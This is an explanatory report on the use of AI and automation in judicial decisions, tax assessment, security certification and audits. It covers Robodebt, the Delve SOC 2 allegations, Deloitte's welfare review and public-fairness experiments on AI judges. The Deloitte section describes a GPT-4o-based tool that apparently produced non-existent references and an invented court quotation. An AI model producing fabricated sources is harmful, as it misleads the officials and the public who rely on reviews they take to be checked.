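Unlike users of the AI arbitrator, the parties can challenge the tentative ruling at the hearing, but they may not know that software wrote it. State rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but no rule requires disclosure.

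The Michigan Supreme Court has used the AI tool Learned Hand since 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal in criminal and civil cases. Errors may be harder to detect in these applications because a supreme court usually rejects them without detailed reasons. If a summary omitted the strongest ground of appeal, the applicant might never find out.

### The Stanford default-judgment tool

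*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, describes an assistant that Stanford researchers built for debt cases in Los Angeles. It only checks legal requirements and does not draft a judgment. The software converts the scanned case file into text and retrieves the pages that seem relevant to a requirement. A language model then copies out the quotations and tables it needs. The software discards any that it cannot find in the original file, and the model bases its recommendation on the rest.

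The tool therefore cannot easily rely on an invented passage, although it can miss a page or misread a real passage. Its accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced the defendants' names with names typical of different racial groups and of men or women.

Court staff review up to 30,000 of these requests a year. In a random sample of 100, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to prevent judgment, but the court had not rejected any of the six on the requirements in question. Staff would still decide every case if they had the tool. The researchers do not plan to deploy it permanently until after their year-long study.

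### Brazil's many small tools

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that Brazil had about 84 million pending cases in 2023 and that its judges each issue an average of 8.6 final rulings per working day. A judge who did nothing else in an eight-hour day would have less than an hour for each ruling. The article is unrelated to the Pakistani chatbot of the same name. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped write the country's rules on AI in courts.

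Brazilian courts have built AI tools for different stages of a case. VICTOR, which the Supreme Court introduced in 2019, flags appeals that may raise one of 28 constitutional questions the court has already recognized as important. It can return "inconclusive", and a civil servant makes the final decision in every case. MARIA, a newer system at the same court, drafts summaries and headnotes for the justices to edit. In Rio de Janeiro's state court, ASSIS drafts whole decisions from the case file and earlier rulings.

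A binding resolution of March 2025 allows AI to help with drafting but forbids judges to ask it what they should decide. It also requires courts to register their AI tools on a national platform and audit the high-risk ones. The ban on asking AI what to decide is hard to apply to a tool like ASSIS, because a draft decision has to favour one side. Unless the judge specifies the outcome beforehand, the software in effect proposes one, and a judge with eight more rulings to write that day may not reconsider it.

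### China's official policy and its incentives

China's top judge, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). AI can still write most of a judgment under that policy. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) describes a judge in Kunshan who used an AI system after the hearing to generate more than 70% of a draft. One question in the case was whether a property management company had fulfilled its duty to keep people safe, an open standard like the builder's duty of reasonable care.

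Shenzhen has gone furthest in building AI into ordinary court work. Its system covers 85 procedures, from filing a case to drafting documents, and cuts the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). The city's main court reports that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*).

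The court attributes this 50% increase to AI, but a comparison of two years cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of cases. The size of the increase is also uncertain. The Chinese Academy of Engineering reports that the city has 1,173 judges and more than 700,000 cases a year, or about 600 per judge. An increase from 600 to 744 cases per judge would be only about a quarter. The two sources may count cases differently, and neither reports whether the judgments were as good as before.

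Judges in one Shenzhen court decide a case first and then have a language model write the reasons. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, argue that this practice is likely to last even if the technology improves, because judges remain responsible for the result. Liu and Li feared that it would reinforce judges' existing beliefs, but their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence.

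Other Chinese systems put more pressure on judges to agree. Ferrari and colleagues cite research reporting that FaXin, a national legal AI model, alerts a supervisor when a judge's decision differs from its recommendation. The system also logs judges' actions for use in their performance reviews. A judge who thinks the recommendation is slightly wrong may accept it to avoid the trouble.

They also cite reports that a system in Hangzhou, Xiao Zhi 3.0, can decide some online shopping, product liability and copyright disputes itself, which would conflict with the national policy that AI must not replace judges. Their account of China relies on public documents and secondary literature, and they admit it is unclear how much AI contributes to decisions overall or whether litigants can refuse it. The reports are therefore weak evidence that any Chinese court lets AI decide alone.

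### Automated tax assessment in Germany

German tax offices issue some income tax assessments without an official considering them, as German law allows. An assessment is a legal determination because it fixes what a person owes. Employers, pension providers and health insurers send the tax office many of the relevant figures electronically. Software combines these with the taxpayer's return, calculates the tax and issues the assessment. The software mostly applies fixed rules that people have programmed, so its success is little evidence that a language model could do the same with less orderly material.

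The law also requires officials to examine every return that a risk filter flags, perhaps because a deduction is unusually large, and a random sample of the others. Officials can select any return themselves. The tax authorities must regularly test whether the filter works, but they may keep its criteria secret so that taxpayers cannot adjust their claims to avoid it.

A taxpayer who disagrees with the assessment has a month to object, free of charge. The tax office must then re-examine the whole case, and if it rejects the objection, the taxpayer can go to a tax court. The German system therefore belongs to the level at which software decides and a person hears appeals.

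### FedRAMP 20x

Certification is less automated. FedRAMP is the US government programme that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Under its traditional procedure, a provider describes in writing how it meets each requirement, and an outside assessor tests a selection of the controls every year. In March 2025 the programme announced FedRAMP 20x, a new procedure intended to validate more than 80% of the requirements automatically.

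Under the new procedure, providers use software to query their own systems and report the results in a form that other computers can read. For example, users must log in with a method that resists phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords). A program can check every account in seconds and repeat the check every few days. It would then find a lapse within the week, whereas Schellman reported Discourse's missed access reviews only after the year had ended.

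No person reviews each of these checks, but people still decide whether to certify the service. An independent assessor examines whether the provider's checks measure what they should, and FedRAMP then decides whether to authorize the service. An official at each agency must also accept the risk of using it. Some requirements also remain hard to automate. For example, a program can confirm that all employees completed their security training, but not that they learned from it.

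### Why these tasks suited automation

In both programmes, the automated part applies clear rules. The correct tax on a given set of figures does not depend on who calculates it, and an account either has the required login method or does not. Developers can therefore test the software on cases with known answers before anyone relies on it. They could not test software this way if it decided whether a builder took reasonable care, because two judges may lawfully disagree about that.

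The data also arrive in a structured form. A German employer reports wages in a fixed field, so the software does not have to work out which number in a letter is the salary. The Stanford tool has to find the date of the last payment in a long file that may include scanned images. It makes most of its errors when finding and interpreting such facts.

The right to object is the strongest protection for individual taxpayers, because they receive the assessment, know their own circumstances and can reach an official at no cost. It does not correct assessments that are too low, because few people object to those, which is one reason for the random sample. FedRAMP has no one in the taxpayer's position. An agency that relies on a false pass may not know that anything is wrong, so the programme depends on repeated checks and an independent assessor.

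The debt cases in Los Angeles show why clear rules are not enough to make automation safe. Most of the requirements are about as definite as those in tax law, and software could probably apply them on its own once it read the files reliably enough. But few defendants respond to these claims, so hardly anyone would object to a wrong judgment. A court automating these cases would have to find the errors itself, for example by having staff check a random sample of judgments before the creditor could garnish the debtor's wages.

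## Certificates and official decisions that failed

A SOC 2 report is useful to customers only if someone independent has checked for faults. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that hundreds of companies had obtained such reports without that check. Two earlier Australian failures, one involving welfare debts and the other a consultant's report, also raise the question of what the responsible people were doing.

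### Delve's SOC 2 reports

Two former MIT students founded Delve in 2023 to sell software that prepares companies for security audits. It was soon valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The fraud allegations come from a former client who uses the pseudonym DeepDelver. In *Delve* (2026), DeepDelver describes a spreadsheet that became public by mistake in late 2025 and linked to hundreds of draft audit reports. In an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak but assured clients that their reports were valid.

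DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests, results and conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, and that audit firms then signed them without checking. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 files, and one sentence about security software on employees' devices appears in 493 of them. That sentence is in the description of the system, which is management's part of the report, so its repetition is weaker evidence for the allegation than repetition in the auditors' parts would be. Delve replies that companies with the same standard controls naturally describe them in similar words.

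The evidence about the auditors' role is stronger. Of the 494 files, 259 are Type 2 reports, which DeepDelver says all contain the same tests and results. Each one states, for example, that the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. Even if every company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the client had described its business.

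An auditor could start from a draft that assumes a clean result and correct it wherever a test finds a problem, so drafts like these do not prove that nobody tested anything. The final reports matter more. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports, using the companies Ziina and Cluely as examples, and found that the audit firm Accorp had added only its digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of every other company in the spreadsheet but shows only a few comparisons. By contrast, Schellman's report on Discourse recorded two missing access reviews. IANS reports that Delve's accuser also alleges that controls passed even though evidence of access reviews was missing.

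Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company describes itself as a software platform that issues no reports. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final opinions, and that clients may choose their own auditor. It also says that the pre-filled board minutes DeepDelver calls fake evidence are templates, which clients must correct. The Tech reports that the founders have called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign".

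In a later statement, quoted on the website of Infinity Compliance, Delve added, "We have never signed an audit report." That does not answer the main allegation, that other firms signed what Delve had written. Delve itself also says that the client receives a draft report before the auditors test the controls. The remaining dispute is over whether the draft already contained the auditors' conclusions and whether the auditors did any work of their own before signing.

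The AICPA has announced that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. The AICPA can act against its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. The start-up investor Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory. Delve is also a defendant in a proposed class action over a data breach at the recruitment company Mercor, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI talent recruiter Mercor hit with suit over March data breach*. The plaintiffs accuse both companies of negligence. None of this is a finding that Delve or its auditors did what DeepDelver alleges.

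The profession was already worried about such arrangements. A month before the allegations, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* warned that auditors' independence could come into question if they accept unrealistic deadlines or if the platform that refers clients to them promises favourable results. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* raises the same concern about a vendor that sells the audit as part of a package and sets the auditor's fee. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor has much the same problem as the pollution auditors in Gujarat, because it could lose future work if it issues an unfavourable report.

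In April 2026 Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, described vendors that allegedly draft boilerplate reports for accountants who sign without doing the work. She said in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that unlicensed people who sign as accountants are breaking state law, but that most firms use technology appropriately. The usual threat against a careless signatory, loss of a licence, does not work on a firm without one.

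Reports of this kind are hard to recognize because a customer who receives a single well-written report has nothing to compare it with. The AICPA now advises peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, to compare several SOC 2 reports, often about five, where they see signs of elevated risk. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest the firm has not adapted its work to each client. Software could make this comparison across all of a firm's reports at once. DeepDelver found the repeated sentence with a simple text search.

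If the allegations are true, they reveal little about AI errors. DeepDelver calls the product "practically devoid of any real AI" and describes mostly pre-filled forms. One exception was a tool that answered about 70% of the questions in customers' security questionnaires. One of its answers was that the company had undergone a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. No such test had taken place, but the tool relied on the company's policies, which included the false claim. DeepDelver admits that the company had knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and, to win business, did not disclose that the answers were false. The false claims came from people, and human auditors signed the reports that made such claims look independently verified.

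### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments. It was simple automation, not AI. Software compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. If the figures did not match, the agency asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the software could divide the annual income evenly among the fortnights and recalculate the benefit.

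Suppose, with simplified rates, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives the full benefit for 13 fortnights, which comes to $6,500, all of it correctly paid. The software averages her $26,000 income over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, the benefit would be $500 − 0.5 × $900, or $50 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that she should have received only $650 and bills her for $5,850.

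Averaging is accurate for people whose income never changes, but many people who claim benefits have irregular work. Australian law bases the benefit on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an annual average does not show. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato by averaging her income was not valid.

The Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021. According to its judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. The government repaid the money and cancelled the remaining debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

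Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. In her 2023 report she called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the inquiry that their sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

Holmes found that government lawyers had warned officials in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year still stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. Holmes concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent. Campbell had described the omission as an oversight. Holmes also found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet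 to be misled because he did not ask why the advice about legislation had changed. Morrison rejects that finding.

Appeals did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in a higher court. The tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, so the rulings helped only the people who had appealed. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but officials never asked for a final version.

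Robodebt shows that a right to object can protect people much less than it appears to. A German taxpayer who disputes an automated assessment usually knows the correct figures, whereas an Australian who received a Robodebt letter had to disprove a debt, often needing records that no longer existed. Before the scheme, staff investigated mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records. Without these investigations, the agency could start up to 20,000 cases a week, about as many as it had previously handled in a year.

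Robodebt's computer did the arithmetic correctly. The error was in the rule that officials told it to apply, so better software would not have prevented it. A language model given the same instruction could produce the same debts and more convincing letters. Robodebt does not show how often a language model would misread a payslip or misunderstand the law under lawful instructions.

### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

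Australia still uses software to help enforce the conditions of its welfare payments. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, the software can automatically suspend job seekers' payments if they miss an appointment or fail to meet another obligation. The employment department paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review the system, including whether its rules matched the law, and published the report in July 2025.

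Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the works the report cited did not exist. One was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Amato's Robodebt case. This error was serious because the case is one of the most important legal authorities for a review of an automated welfare system.

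In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, with the reference list cut from 141 entries to 127 and an added disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte did not publicly blame the tool for the errors, but language models are well known for inventing references, as they have in court filings. Deloitte repaid only the last instalment of its fee.

The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be right, since a reviewer can find faults in a computer system without citing any academic work. Rudge was less convinced, because the corrected version sometimes replaced one invented source with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original statement had not been based on any particular source. Readers cannot settle the question from the corrected report alone, because references added afterwards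 do not show how Deloitte reached its conclusion.

The report was consulting work and did not certify that the penalties were lawful. The department still relied on it much as a customer relies on an auditor's opinion. This is the only one of the three cases in which AI very probably produced the errors.

### Why the responsible people did not prevent the failures

Each case had an accountable person or firm. Audit firms signed the reports for Delve's clients, and each client's management signed its own assertion. Australian social security law treats a computer program's decision as one made by the secretary, the department's most senior official. Deloitte put its name on its report and had a reputation to protect.

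The simplest explanation for the errors in Deloitte's report is that nobody checked the references properly. Looking up all 141 at five minutes each would have taken about 12 hours, a small part of the work on an A$440,000 project. The department could also have checked them before it published the report, but clients tend to assume that an expert firm has checked its own work. Rudge found the errors because he knew the field well enough to be surprised by a book's title.

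If DeepDelver is right about Delve, the problem was a shared interest in not checking, more than carelessness. The client wanted a clean report, Delve had promised a quick one, and the auditor wanted more clients. The client's customers stood to lose, but they had no part in the arrangement, and a human signature gave them little protection.

Robodebt is the hardest case for the view that an accountable person will prevent a bad decision. Unlike an accountant rushed into signing AI drafts, senior officials had years to object, and they had the information and authority to do so. But they had less reason to object, because the scheme promised large savings that its political supporters wanted, and the people who received the debts had little influence. Taxpayers paid the compensation, and the consequences for officials came late. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former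 officials had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not penalize those who had already left.

Accountability was still useful afterwards. Amato could sue a government department, the Royal Commission could question the people who had designed the scheme, and Deloitte had to return some of its fee. If software had acted and no one had been legally responsible for it, the victims would have found it harder to get their money back. But Robodebt lasted four years, and a person who has lost a benefit needs the mistake corrected within weeks.

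Outsiders exposed the errors in both Australian cases, and an outsider made the allegations about Delve. DeepDelver had hundreds of leaked reports to compare, Amato had lawyers from a legal aid organization, and Rudge had specialist knowledge. These cases are a reason to publish more of the evidence behind certificates and automated decisions, although companies will not want to reveal details of their security. They are also a reason to give regulators software that looks for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of audits in which no customer left.

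### How common such failures are

These cases cannot show how often certificates and official decisions fail. All three became known because something went badly wrong and somebody noticed. An accountant who refuses to sign a bad report, or an official who stops an unlawful scheme at the planning stage, rarely makes the news. Undetected failures are missing too. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says that the practices alleged at Delve are probably unusual, but that there is no way to tell how widespread they are.

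Readers can easily mistake the scale of a failure for its frequency. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but it was one scheme with one unlawful method, so we can't infer from the number of victims what share of automated welfare systems break the law. Similarly, 493 files with the same sentence came from one company's leak and are not a sample of all SOC 2 reports.

The cases also cannot show whether AI would do better or worse than people. In Robodebt and the alleged conduct at Delve, people made the decisive choices, while Deloitte's staff used AI and failed to catch errors it probably made. None of the cases includes a comparable group in which AI worked alone or people did the same task without software.

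Measuring the failure rate requires checking certificates that nobody has complained about, as the researchers in Gujarat did with independent readings at the plants. A similar study of SOC 2 reports would pick companies at random, repeat the auditors' tests and count the controls that had not worked as reported.

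## Surveys of judges, professionals and the public

Scandals reveal uses of AI that went wrong. Surveys also cover ordinary use, but only as far as respondents know how they and their staff use AI and are willing to report it.

### What American federal judges use AI for

In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University emailed a questionnaire to 502 federal judges, chosen at random from 1,738, and 112 answered (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*). Of those who answered, about 62% had used at least one AI tool in their work. Legal research was the most common purpose (30%), followed by reviewing documents (16%). Five judges (4.5%) used AI to "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) to "make decisions".

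Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) says that 22% of the judges surveyed used any of the AI tools weekly or daily and another 20% used them "rarely", so "adoption" is a strong word for what many of them do. The most popular tool was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database that lawyers have used for decades.

Fifteen judges also gave conflicting answers. They reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly, but later ticked "I don't use AI in my work". They may have thought that a database feature did not count as AI, since the questionnaire did not define the term. The share of judges who use AI is 62% if these fifteen are counted as users and 49% if they are not. Another judge reported using no AI tools but receiving research findings from a spouse who does.

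The 390 judges who did not reply are a larger source of uncertainty. The share of AI users in the whole sample could range from 14%, if none of the non-respondents uses AI, to 91%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey's margin of error of 9 percentage points covers only random sampling error. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, or users may have stayed silent after the publicity about judges who issued rulings with invented citations. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeal courts.

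The figure on making decisions is the most relevant to delegation but the least informative, because only two judges answered yes. If it held for all federal judges, about 30 would be using AI to make decisions, but with so few positive answers the true number could be anywhere from a handful to about 100. The questionnaire also did not define making a decision with AI, so the two judges may have meant letting software choose the winner of a case or something much smaller, such as setting the length of a hearing.

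Judges' comments suggest that most of those who allow AI try to keep it out of their decisions. One who lets law clerks use it for research wrote, "we make the decision. We write the opinions." But several judges did not know whether their clerks used AI, and 24% had no official policy on it. The survey is therefore decent evidence that judges use AI for research, but weak evidence of how much it influences their decisions.

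### Court staff in other countries

UNESCO (2024), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, found similar levels of use in a survey that began in late 2023. Of the "judicial operators" who answered, 44% had used AI tools for work. Only 9% reported that their organization had issued guidelines or provided training on AI. This figure measures what organizations offered and does not show how many people attended training, though people sometimes cite it that way. Among the American judges, 39% remembered being offered training and 29% had taken it up.

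UNESCO's term covers prosecutors, lawyers and legal researchers as well as judges. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports that 563 people from 96 countries answered, an average of about six per country. Half of those who had used AI had done so only once or about once a month. UNESCO drew the respondents from its own network, so they may know more about AI than their colleagues.

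Sabra reports in *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* that 6% of respondents told UNESCO they used AI output without verifying it. This is probably an underestimate, because few lawyers would want to admit it and some who think they checked will have checked badly. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, reports that 73% wanted mandatory regulation.

In Colombia, Gutiérrez and Peralta surveyed court staff who had signed up for a 50-hour course on AI. About a third used AI for work when the course began, as did nearly half of those who answered at the end. More than 80% of the users relied on free versions, which may share what people type with outside companies. Staff at a court that offers no approved tool may therefore put confidential case files into a public one.

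### Lawyers' answers and lawyers' interests

Professionals' views on AI draw on close knowledge of their work, but may also reflect their financial interest in it. In early 2024 the information company Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,128 professionals in English-speaking countries, including lawyers, accountants and risk specialists. Gutiérrez and Peralta report that 85% of those in the legal field thought generative AI *could* be applied to their work, but only 51% thought it *should* be.

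Self-interest might explain some of this difference. In 2023 LexisNexis, a competitor of Thomson Reuters, surveyed American lawyers, law students and members of the public, and the main concern they expressed in their own words was losing jobs. But the lawyers in the Thomson Reuters survey also objected that AI's answers were unreliable, which was a good objection to the models of early 2024.

Some of lawyers' and auditors' interests favor AI. An audit firm that charges a fixed fee gains if software does the testing, as long as the law still requires an accountant's signature. Such a firm has a financial reason to welcome AI as an assistant and to oppose it as a signatory, whatever the evidence about accuracy. The two companies that ran the surveys also have an interest, because they sell AI tools to lawyers. Thomson Reuters also took its sample from its own database.

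The question was also too broad to show which tasks respondents would delegate to AI. A lawyer who says that AI should be applied to legal work may mean searching for cases or sending out advice that nobody has read. A more useful survey would ask about a specific act, such as issuing a SOC 2 opinion without an accountant's review, and would include the customers who rely on the opinion.

### How fair people think an AI judge is

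Lord Reed suspected that people would not trust an AI system that decided a dispute over their child. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested a similar intuition. In September 2020 they gave each of 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a man called John Smith. In the first, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he thinks arrived with a smudged lens. In the second, he asks for bail after police find marijuana in his car. In the third, he faces sentencing for manslaughter because a teller died of a heart attack while John was robbing a bank.

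The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm decided John's case, whether he had a hearing, and whether the decision was "interpretable". John lost in every version, and the researchers described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair.

On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the person. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. This order is consistent with people minding AI more when more is at stake, but the differences between the stories were small enough to be due to chance.

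The type of case affected fairness ratings more than whether the judge was human or AI. The algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence for manslaughter scored about 4.4 for fairness, while the human arbitrator who refused his refund scored 3.6. Participants may have thought John deserved the refund and rated the procedure lower because he didn't get it. If so, the ratings partly reflect views about the outcome, although this would affect the human and AI versions equally.

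In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 5,000 people, using only the bail story, and found a gap of 0.58 points. The average ratings below are calculated from their published estimates.

| Bail procedure | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Decision not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Decision interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 |

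The AI judge's average ratings are all slightly above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not reject it outright. A hearing or an interpretable decision raised the ratings of both AI and human judges by a similar amount. If the two effects add up, an AI judge with both would score about 4.4, the same as a human judge with neither.

Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could help where people now get neither, such as when an official refuses a benefit based only on written documents. It would not help in an ordinary court that already holds hearings, because a human judge who offers the same things still scores about half a point higher.

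In the experiment, "interpretable" also meant something stricter than giving clear reasons. Participants read that the judge had followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted and how a different fact would have changed the result. A language model that writes a fluent justification does not meet this standard, and neither do most human judges. The experiment therefore does not show that well-written reasons would narrow the gap.

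The effect of a hearing is surprising because in the AI version John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. The participants evidently thought that speaking to the machine had some value. But they were only imagining John's hearing, and someone who had just lost their liberty after talking to a computer might feel differently.

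Participants' doubts about whether the algorithm was accurate and thorough seemed to explain more of the gap than doubts about whether it understood John or let him have his say. If so, published evidence of accuracy could narrow the gap, which would support Vos's prediction that people will accept machine-made decisions once they prove reliable. But this part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants had doubts about accuracy even though the researchers had told them the algorithm was very accurate. People might also disbelieve good test results published by a court.

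### A human reviewer who barely looks

Most of the AI systems that courts and arbitration bodies now use keep a person in charge, so it is more practical to ask how people see decisions made by a person with help from an algorithm. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, an algorithm, or a person who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. The human judge's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, NJB's notice of a talk on the study.

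Adding a human judge with the final say closed the gap, even when that judge hardly examined the case. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token reviewer makes a bad automated procedure look acceptable. Green made the same criticism of human oversight policies, and this result is experimental evidence that the tactic could work on the public.

In another experiment, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but saw decisions by a human and an AI together much as they saw human ones. An earlier survey, which the National Center for State Courts (2023) summarizes, divided a court decision into four stages, from gathering information to carrying out the result, and found that people generally favoured low levels of automation.

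In the study by Chen and colleagues, adding a human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority group did. Both results may be due to some people expecting unfair treatment from human judges, which would make them less worried about AI replacing a judge and less reassured by a human reviewer. However, the studies measured different things, and neither tested this explanation.

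The review also cites a 2018 Pew Research Center poll in which 42% of Americans found it acceptable to use an automated risk score for people up for parole and 56% did not. The poll was conducted before ChatGPT was released and was about risk scores, so it is a poor guide to what people would now think of an AI judge.

### People who cannot afford a court

In all the experiments by Chen and his colleagues, John's case gets a decision, but people who cannot afford to sue never get one. They might accept an AI judge more readily if the alternative is no judge. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that a human judge would take two years, or that John would have to drop the claim without an AI judge. It would be better still to ask people who have abandoned a claim.

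AI courts would not automatically reach such people either. UNDP estimates that 150 million adults in Southeast Asia, a third of the adult population, still lack digital access, and warns that AI in the justice system may bypass those who need it most. Surveys that recruit participants online, as the first two American experiments did, also leave out people without digital access.

### Why acceptance matters and what it cannot settle

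Public acceptance matters to courts for practical reasons. According to research that Chen and colleagues cite, people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. Sabra adds that people who distrust AI decisions may appeal to human judges more often, which would use up some of the time the AI saved. Many people would also say that a court in a democracy should give people a procedure they can accept, even if another would make slightly fewer mistakes.

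The participants in these experiments gave their impressions of a short description, without seeing any evidence of whether the judge was right. Their ratings are therefore not evidence of how well AI decides. The ratings for brief human review are the clearest example. The hurried checks in Los Angeles let through debt claims that the court should have refused, but a member of the public who knew only that a person had checked each claim would probably have called the procedure fair.
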